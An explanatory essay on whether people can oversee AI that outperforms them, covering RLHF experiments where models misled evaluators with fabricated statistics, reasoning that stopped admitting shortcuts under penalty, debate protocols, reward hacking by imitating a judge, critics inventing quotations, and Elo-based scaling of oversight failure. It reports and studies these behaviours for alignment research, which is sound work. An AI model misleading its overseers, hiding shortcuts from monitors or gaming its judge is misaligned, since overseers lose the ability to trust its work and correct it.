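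In the third case, the flawed work is no more convincing than before, but the AI has moved on to problems it rarely solves. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this effect in mathematics. A language model tried each problem repeatedly until an answer passed an automatic check. When people examined the passing answers, they found that 28% were wrong on problems that needed relatively few attempts, rising to 35% and then 49% as the number of attempts needed grew. An overseer should be most suspicious of approved answers to problems the AI rarely solves, which are often the ones people most want it to solve.

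The last row of the table shows that a better AI can make up for a more gullible reviewer. If training raised the share of sound work from 10% to 47%, she could accept 40% of the flawed work and be no worse off. The argument therefore depends on whether training for approval mostly improves the work or makes bad work look better.

### Did training teach models to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train a language model on people's approval. Developers first collect human ratings of the model's answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

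Wen and colleagues tested small language models before and after such training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers because other people had worked on the questions without a time limit and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

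Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The evaluators also got worse at judging:

| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of answers to the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
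| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazy. The trained model fabricated more believable evidence, including statistics, and kept its arguments consistent where the untrained one had sometimes contradicted itself. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

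Later work has cast doubt on the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward model had never seen the passages. It saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it couldn't reward accuracy. The model being trained saw passages cut so short that 86% to 88% of them lacked enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to sound correct instead. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also cut off.

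Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the version that used general chatbot ratings. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason in writing before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and a rising score no longer came with falling accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern didn't return. The missing text may therefore not fully explain the original result.

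They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions, and they don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The finding that people accepted far more of the trained models' wrong answers still holds, but it no longer shows that ordinary training would produce such models. The faulty version resembles an extreme hard-to-supervise task, because the system assigning the reward had no way to tell what was true. In the corrected version, the truth was available, and training for approval made the answers better. Both results fit the view that the danger depends on how well the judge can reward accuracy, but neither shows how much real research is hard enough to judge that the danger arises.

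### Persuasion without accuracy

The models in that experiment were small by today's standards, with about seven billion parameters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger ones in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy for the United Kingdom on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the topics and been paid to research them. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

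AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in a separate experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage probably came from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims per conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated ($r = 0.05$) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

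That is a problem for an overseer who judges an AI's case by whether it feels well supported. But the listeners were not overseers and had no duty to check anything or reward for being right, and many policy questions have no agreed right answer. The AI's influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later.

The experiment also suggests a defence. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. An overseer can impose similar limits because she decides what to read and how fast. The engineer could ask for the five claims that matter most to a schedule and have somebody check each one. The AI would still be as persuasive as a well-prepared champion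 debater, but she would have time to look things up.

### Experts judging research proposals

Alignment researchers should be harder to mislead about their own field than members of the public are about government policy, but they may still find it hard to recognise good work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in two separate pairs, and then revised their scores. The study measured how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal.

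Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores were far apart, which gave a final set of 92 comparisons with an estimated agreement of 77%.

A rough calculation shows what such figures might mean for accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

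$$\text{agreement} = a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

On these assumptions, the 53% agreement before discussion implies that an individual researcher was right about 62% of the time ($a \approx 0.62$), and the 68% agreement on the confident preferences afterwards implies 80% ($a = 0.80$). If the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often than their accuracy warrants, and the true figures will be lower.

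Some disagreements were easy to fix, as when one person had misread a proposal. Others were about whether a technique would work, which a conversation can't settle. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so even the final 77% measures consensus and not accuracy. Experts can agree and still be wrong, as physicists were about the aether.

The researchers couldn't hand the job to an AI either. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched their preferences in 60% of the 92 comparisons. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, but a model that did so would have learned to predict what researchers prefer, including any mistaken preferences.

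### When the AI's written reasoning stops mentioning shortcuts

An overseer who can't tell from the finished work whether an AI cut corners might look at how the AI produced it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often includes explicit plans to take shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This is useful evidence, but training can make it unreliable too.

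*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

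If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, since

$$1.26 \times \frac{36.4}{11.2} \approx 4.1.$$

Anyone who tracked cheating by searching the reasoning for admissions would have thought that cheating was falling fast. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in admissions.

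The model need not have planned to deceive anyone. Reasoning that mentioned a shortcut lost points, so training made such reasoning rarer, just as the grid company's retraining got rid of the clashes that its engineer noticed. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Developers can reduce this kind of optimisation pressure by following that rule. They can't so easily avoid putting pressure on the finished work, because people want work that they approve of.

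### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, people check whether some measurement improved. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. These questions are fuzzier, but scientists have a good record of answering them, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments that expose mistakes and to formal methods such as mathematics. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people have to rely mainly on thinking about the question, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker.

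Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research is normal science. For instance, researchers can test whether a method catches planted faults, or whether a change in training makes a model cheat less. If AI can safely do a great deal of this work, it can also help with the remaining conceptual work, because it can study how to evaluate research. It could run thousands of experiments on which review methods catch errors, including methods in which other AI systems help the judge, and on how models behave when nobody can check them.

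Part of the reply is that judges can look beyond the work itself. Carlsmith compares two ways to evaluate a textbook on string theory. A reader can try to follow its claims, or can check the authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews. For AI, the second approach means studying how well good behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it at level 3.

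Carlsmith also sets a lower target than judging a superintelligence. The AIs doing the research only need to match the best human experts, whose work people already evaluate in peer review. The difference, he admits, is that reviewers usually know a colleague is honestly trying to do good research. He gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent. That is reasonable if the suspect couldn't have invented such a story, but a superintelligent suspect could have, so the detail and consistency would be weaker evidence.

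He expects commercial pressure to help, since companies that want AI to design drugs or plan business strategies also need to tell good work from work that only looks good. But he accepts that alignment is a worse case than most, because a company can retry an ordinary training run ruined by a flawed idea, while a flaw in a safety assessment might leave no second chance. He also doubts that the available aids can close every gap. A large team of untrained online workers would probably fail to evaluate new work in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems argue about it.

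### Where the two sides still differ

Bowkis and colleagues based their outline of automated research partly on Carlsmith's. Like Carlsmith, they think that human judgement is least reliable on questions where neither experiment nor proof can correct it, and that alignment research can't avoid such questions entirely.

They differ over how much of the research people can check by experiment. Carlsmith counts a test of a model's honesty as normal science, because people can inspect the design, examine the data and repeat the test. Bowkis and colleagues stress the choices inside such a test, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a doubtful response. An agent could get every measurement right and still be wrong about whether the test reveals anything about honesty in real use. Similarly, the engineer can confirm that a storm simulation ran correctly, but she also has to decide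 whether the simulated storm is enough like a real one.

They also disagree about what success on checkable tasks shows. Carlsmith thinks that studying an AI's behaviour can provide extremely powerful evidence if the AI isn't scheming, even without much insight into its internal workings. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm that good performance has carried over to a task that nobody can mark. In the physics example, success at level 2 is evidence about level 3 only if the step from level 2 to level 3 is much like the step from level 1 to level 2. This is plausible for physics problems, but less so for the step from running a safety experiment to deciding whether a hundred such experiments show that a system is safe to release, because that decision requires estimating which experiments might all be wrong together.

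Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could test part of this dispute. Researchers could use tasks that experts can judge but novices can't, and measure which methods bring the novices' verdicts closer to the experts'. They could have agents redo a finished research project that is too recent to be in their training data, and check whether the agents reach the known result. Or one team could have an AI hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with AI help, tried to find them. If the reviewers caught nearly all the errors on fuzzy questions as well as crisp ones, Carlsmith's optimism would look justified. But each of these tests needs someone who already knows the right answer, so none of them can directly measure how people would do on research beyond every expert.

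## Can help from other AI systems let a weaker judge decide correctly?

An overseer who can't tell whether an AI's work is right might get help from a second, equally capable AI that has a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. This is a leading idea in *scalable oversight*, the search for ways a weaker overseer can reliably supervise a more capable AI. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it.

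*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI through debate. Two equally capable debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to attack the other's errors. In the original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may even give the same one. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where that holds.

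### Settling the last disputed point

Suppose the grid engineer has a schedule that takes a transformer out of service in the second week of March, and she can't follow the load calculations behind it. The AI that wrote the schedule says it is safe. A second AI, the critic, says one town would lose power that week. The first AI replies that the town has another supply line with enough capacity. The critic answers that a repair crew will have that line switched off. The first AI says the crew finishes on the Friday before. The two now disagree about one date, which the engineer can look up in the crew's work order.

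She never had to check whether the second line had enough capacity, because the critic didn't challenge that claim and would have won by showing it was false. She also had to keep listening after she felt sure, since halfway through the exchange she would have rejected the schedule without knowing when the crew would finish. Irving and colleagues therefore want a debate to continue until neither side thinks it can change the judge's mind again.

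This debate covered one town in one week, out of a schedule that covers every town, line and week of the year. Its outcome is good evidence about the rest of the schedule only if the critic picked the weakest point it could find. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where a novice can't evaluate a professional's move but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

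Debate can also reduce how much of a long calculation the judge has to check. Suppose the two AIs simulate the grid hour by hour, agree about its state on 1 January, and disagree about its state at the end of the year. The engineer asks both for its state at the midpoint. If they agree there, the dispute comes from the second half of the year, and otherwise it comes from the first half. She then repeats the question on the disputed half. A year has 8,760 hours, so after 14 halvings she has a single hour to check. The computation of $10^{15}$ steps that would take a person 32 million years needs 50 halvings.

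This works only if each step fully determines the next. If the simulation includes chance events such as storms, a dishonest debater could choose weather that is plausible in each hour but extremely unlikely over the whole year. Irving and colleagues had no general solution to this problem.

### What a perfect judge could decide

Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version of debate in which the judge is a *polynomial-time* algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. If both debaters play optimally, this judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using an amount of memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

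The proof builds on the definition of NP. Let $H$ be the judge's quick test. If one AI may offer evidence $x$ for the judge to test, the judge can decide the questions in NP. An opponent who may reply with $y$ makes the standard stricter, since $x$ must now survive every possible reply. Further rounds add further layers:

$$\exists x_1\, \forall y_1\, \exists x_2\, \forall y_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots)$$

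In words, the first debater has an opening statement and an answer to each of the opponent's possible replies, so that the judge's test comes out "yes" whatever the opponent says. A forced checkmate has the same form. If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, these formulas can express every problem in PSPACE.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge has a test that never fails, conditions that real debates don't meet. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, and they also ran a small experiment. Two programs could see a handwritten digit, while the judge, a third program, saw only six of its pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false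 digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time if the dishonest one could change its answer during the debate.

### A flaw that neither side can find

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where the error is. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update*, and they encountered it in experiments where people debated one another.

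The standard example uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater can run a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But finding which one requires factoring the number, which nobody can do in a reasonable time. If each round contains one false claim among ten, an honest debater who guesses will reach the flaw after six rounds in only one debate out of a million.

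Many correct arguments are too long to search, so the judge can't reject every argument of that length. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of the debate. One AI, the *prover*, still splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether the figure is too high or too low. The debate moves to that claim, and the prover's reward depends on how wrong the estimator was.

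Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, and gives the conclusion, which needs all ten, almost no chance. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is only 10 points too low and the prover earns little. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate will be off by about one point. A prover that knew all ten claims were true would earn much more, because it could show that the estimator was badly wrong about the conclusion.

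Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without needing vastly more computing power. But the bound on the estimator's extra work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only when each split has only a few claims.

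The honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the conclusion only slightly. "Most studies find that this drug works" is stable if two-thirds of them do, because a few bad studies wouldn't change the majority. A hundred-step proof is unstable because one wrong step ruins it. An estimator could put a 1% doubt on each step and reject the whole proof without contradicting itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical steps to a proof assistant such as Lean. Otherwise, their method rejects unstable arguments as a precaution, including correct ones.

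A July 2026 revision corrected an error that an earlier definition of stability had introduced into the theorem's main proof. An AI also may not learn the strategy that the theory recommends. When Guan and Hou (2026) trained AI systems on this kind of game in *When Debate Fails*, the systems settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

### Experiments with human judges

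To test debate, researchers need questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) let the debaters, but not the judge, read a science-fiction story, then had the judge choose between two answers to a question about it. Debate beat consultancy. But the judge mainly lacked facts, which a debater could supply by quoting the story. An engineer overseeing a superhuman scheduler may have all the data and still not see what follows from it.

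Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid no information from the judges and chose subjects that few people know about. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. Some judges picked the statement that seemed true, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 made three short arguments each, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges questioned a single AI instead, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

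This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than you might expect from 507 participants, because they were split across five versions of the experiment, with only about a hundred in each. With groups of that size, the final gap of about nine points between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so its members would have moved up towards 50% if they had simply guessed again. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still wrong on about two questions in five.

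An overseer might do better by acting only on verdicts she feels sure of. When Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had judged debates on the same question, 61% were right. A little over a quarter of them rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75% of that group were right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had less success with two simpler kinds of help. They gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4, an older model, answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants just talked to the model, while the other half first read its arguments for both answers. The arguments helped people when the model was wrong but gave them no advantage overall.

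In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online, and half also had a research guide the model had written. The guide gave no overall advantage either. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The engineer could likewise spend an afternoon checking a faulty schedule and end up more confident in it.

### Why the results conflict

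Whether debate looks useful depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. In many experiments, including Carro and colleagues', the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, the model gave the answer it thought was right, an arrangement called *open consultancy*, so a judge who always believed the model would score as well as it did.

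The table shows how much this matters. It assumes a judge who is right 80% of the time after a debate.

| How the consultant gets its answer | Judge who always believes the consultant | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assign it at random | 50% | 30 points |
| Model chooses and is right 75% of the time | 75% | 5 points |
| Model chooses and is right 95% of the time | 95% | −15 points |

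Some judges believe almost everything they are told. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that an AI judge in one earlier study sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. If it did so equally often for right and wrong answers, its accuracy would have been 50%. The speaker's group later trained a judge with better-calibrated confidence, and debate was still the only method in which a stronger debater made the judge significantly more accurate. So the judge's gullibility can't explain all of debate's advantage.

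A model's accuracy also limits how much any help can add. If the model is right three times out of four, a method that improves people's verdicts by 12 points when the model is wrong but worsens them by 4 points when it is right gains nothing overall. Recchia and colleagues therefore think new methods should have to beat simple deference. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. Part of the benefit probably came from people answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, and this benefit will shrink as models learn more.

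But an overseer cares about more than average accuracy. If the engineer always defers to the model, she catches none of its errors. If one of those errors would black out a region, she might reasonably prefer a method that catches half of the dangerous schedules, even if it also makes her send back some good ones.

### Judges that check and judges that summarise

AI judges allow much larger experiments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model write a program or solve a visual logic puzzle. A copy of that model could agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem, and neither debater had to defend an answer it disagreed with. They compared debate with open consultancy, so debate had no artificial advantage.

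Debate helped in three of the five pairings. The scores below are out of 100 and give equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last column shows how often the judge had done its own checking in a reviewed set of correct verdicts.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
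| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the criticism. When the critic named an input that would break a program, for example, the judge traced how the program would handle it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what each side had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Still, a company could measure whether both conditions hold before relying on a debate.

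Critics that know only what the first AI knows may add little. Young (2026) proves in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* that, in a mathematical model, debate's advantage over feedback from a single AI depends on how much the debaters' knowledge differs. If they learned from identical data, the two methods are roughly equivalent. Elasky and colleagues' results show that a critic can still help a weaker judge when it is a copy of the model it criticises, perhaps because it looks for faults that the original wasn't looking for.

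Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues left out the later exchanges in the three successful pairings, 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. These experiments support giving the judge a second opinion from a good critic, which is simpler than the long exchanges that debate theory relies on to narrow a dispute to one point.

Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to about 48%. The larger judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate, which could still mislead them.

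### Training with a critic

Debate might be most valuable during training, when an AI can learn over many attempts to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition mathematics with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to put comments in its answers that imitated the judge. About 90% of its answers did this by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy rose to a slightly higher peak and stayed near it. The peaks were 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model that trained on the true answers, so the critic closed

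$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points. On a task where nobody knows the answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words. It still used capital letters and exaggerated minor ambiguities. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the first AI reply then made the judge more reliable, so later exchanges can help if the judge is weak enough. The word limit also keeps the critic from fully explaining real flaws that take more than 150 words.

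In another experiment, they rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, whether or not the first AI's answer was right. The critic improved slowly, although a critic that only had to classify the answers itself learned to do so accurately. An AI can therefore detect that an answer is wrong and still have great trouble convincing a weaker judge. Human judges might be easier or harder to convince than this one, which resembled the models it was judging.

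### Mistakes that judges share

Debate is no protection if the judge makes predictable mistakes, because a dishonest debater can steer towards them. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Suppose a judge decides 99% of possible final questions correctly. If a dishonest debater could bring the debate to any one of 100 such questions, and the judge's errors were independent, the chance that at least one of them would fool the judge is

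$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

With 300 questions to choose from, it is 95%. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for fixed statements and couldn't search for weak spots, so the study's results may overstate how well people would do against an AI that could search for them.

Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 71% of the time. But if a question misleads most people, so that each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues have since argued, in a paper that Carro and colleagues discuss, that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the danger.

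Carro and colleagues got their best results with people by grouping human judges' verdicts and counting votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges brought the final figure to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

Discussion changed the verdicts of AI juries. In juries of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In juries with different models and assigned personalities, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion favored correct answers. An engineer who wanted a jury to check her schedules would do better to add a meteorologist and a power-flow specialist than six colleagues with the same training as hers.

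### A sound decision or the better argument

Supporters of debate have hoped that judges would understand the correct answer as well as choose it. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the aim as reaching a point where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". This would be comprehension-based oversight with better tools.

Irving and colleagues' own example makes this doubtful. Two AIs disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. They narrow the dispute to whether one statement about "functors" follows from three others. The judge doesn't know what a functor is, but can see that the statement follows and awards the win accordingly. The judge has assessed one small step on its merits but understands no more of the proof than before.

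The engineer's grounds for deciding depend on how the debate goes. If the work order had shown the second line still out of service, she would have seen for herself that the town would lose power, and she would have rejected the schedule on its merits. But the date on the order is Friday, so she learns only that one objection fails. She signs because a capable critic was trying to win and raised no stronger objection. She is trusting the contest, which requires evidence that the critic was good enough to find a serious flaw and wasn't colluding with its opponent. As with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, she may have good reasons to accept the result without having judged it on its merits.

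Picking the better argument may be enough if that argument supports the right answer. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) propose measuring a debate's design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. On that measure, the judge's understanding matters only insofar as it affects the verdict. The effect may be large, since debate helped Elasky and colleagues' judges only where the judges tested the critic's claims themselves.

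Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two of the researchers behind the Google experiment, expect people to have an even smaller part in individual decisions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about that work, they think AI judges will supply most training rewards, while people design the rules of debate, audit the results and improve the method. At the grid company, the engineer would judge debates instead of schedules. She could plant faults in old schedules and count how often the critic exposed them and the judge agreed. That would give her a track record for the method much faster than waiting for blackouts, but only for the kinds of fault somebody had thought to plant.

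## How quickly does oversight weaken as the gap grows?

Experiments with debate and other aids measure oversight as a percentage, which can fall slowly or quickly, whereas the capability-gap argument treats oversight as something people either have or lose. Suppose the grid engineer catches 90% of the dangerous schedules that today's AI proposes. If she would catch 85% of those from next year's AI, the company has time to adapt its methods, but if she would catch only 30%, it should probably keep today's AI.

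Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this decline. They had language models of different strengths play games in which a "Houdini" tries to get something past a "Guard". The Guard acts as the overseer and is usually the weaker model.

### Ratings borrowed from chess

Chess players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the AI's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

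$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Every 400 points by which the AI leads divides the overseer's odds by ten:

| AI's lead in points | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9.1% |
| 800 | 1.0% |

On this model, oversight weakens gradually, but a 50% chance of success is already far too low for dangerous decisions. Engels and colleagues mention that American regulators want the risk of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000 per year. Under the formula, an overseer must be 1,600 points ahead of the AI to fail only once in 10,000 games. Oversight could therefore become too unreliable while the overseer is still more capable than the AI.

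Some evidence suggests that AI judges become less accurate as their lead over the model they are judging shrinks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro compared pairs of answers, one of which drew on a user's feedback and should have been better. It chose correctly 80.8% of the time when the much weaker Qwen3-8B had written the answers, but only 54.6% of the time when the writer was closer to its own level. The two sets of answers may have differed in other ways, but Qwen3-8B also judged its own set and chose correctly only 67.6% of the time, less often than Gemini did on the same answers.

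### When extra intelligence stops helping

General intelligence isn't the same as skill at a particular game. Engels and colleagues measure general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then describe skill at a game, $E$, as a function of general ability, $g$:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha (g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

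Below $g_1$ the player is incompetent, and slightly more general ability makes no difference. For example, a bright toddler loses at chess as reliably as any other toddler. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill. Above $g_2$ the player has mastered the game and more general ability no longer helps, which Engels and colleagues call *saturation*.

The first test of the curve used a simple game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win, however capable the opponent is, by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the three phases, levelling off once models had found the winning strategy.

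Saturation is a problem for the capability-gap argument because the gap in intelligence can keep growing while the overseer's chances stay the same. Even before saturation, a low $\alpha$ slows the decline in those chances. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 for both players, the AI's 400-point lead in general intelligence becomes a 200-point lead in the game. An overseer who would win half her games against an equal then wins 24% of her games against the AI, instead of the 9.1% she would win if the full 400-point lead carried over.

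But the overseer's skill can also level off. If it levels off while the AI's skill is still rising, giving her a more capable assistant won't help. It is also much easier to know that a counting game has a skill ceiling than to know whether hiding a flaw in a maintenance schedule has one.

### A gap of 400 points

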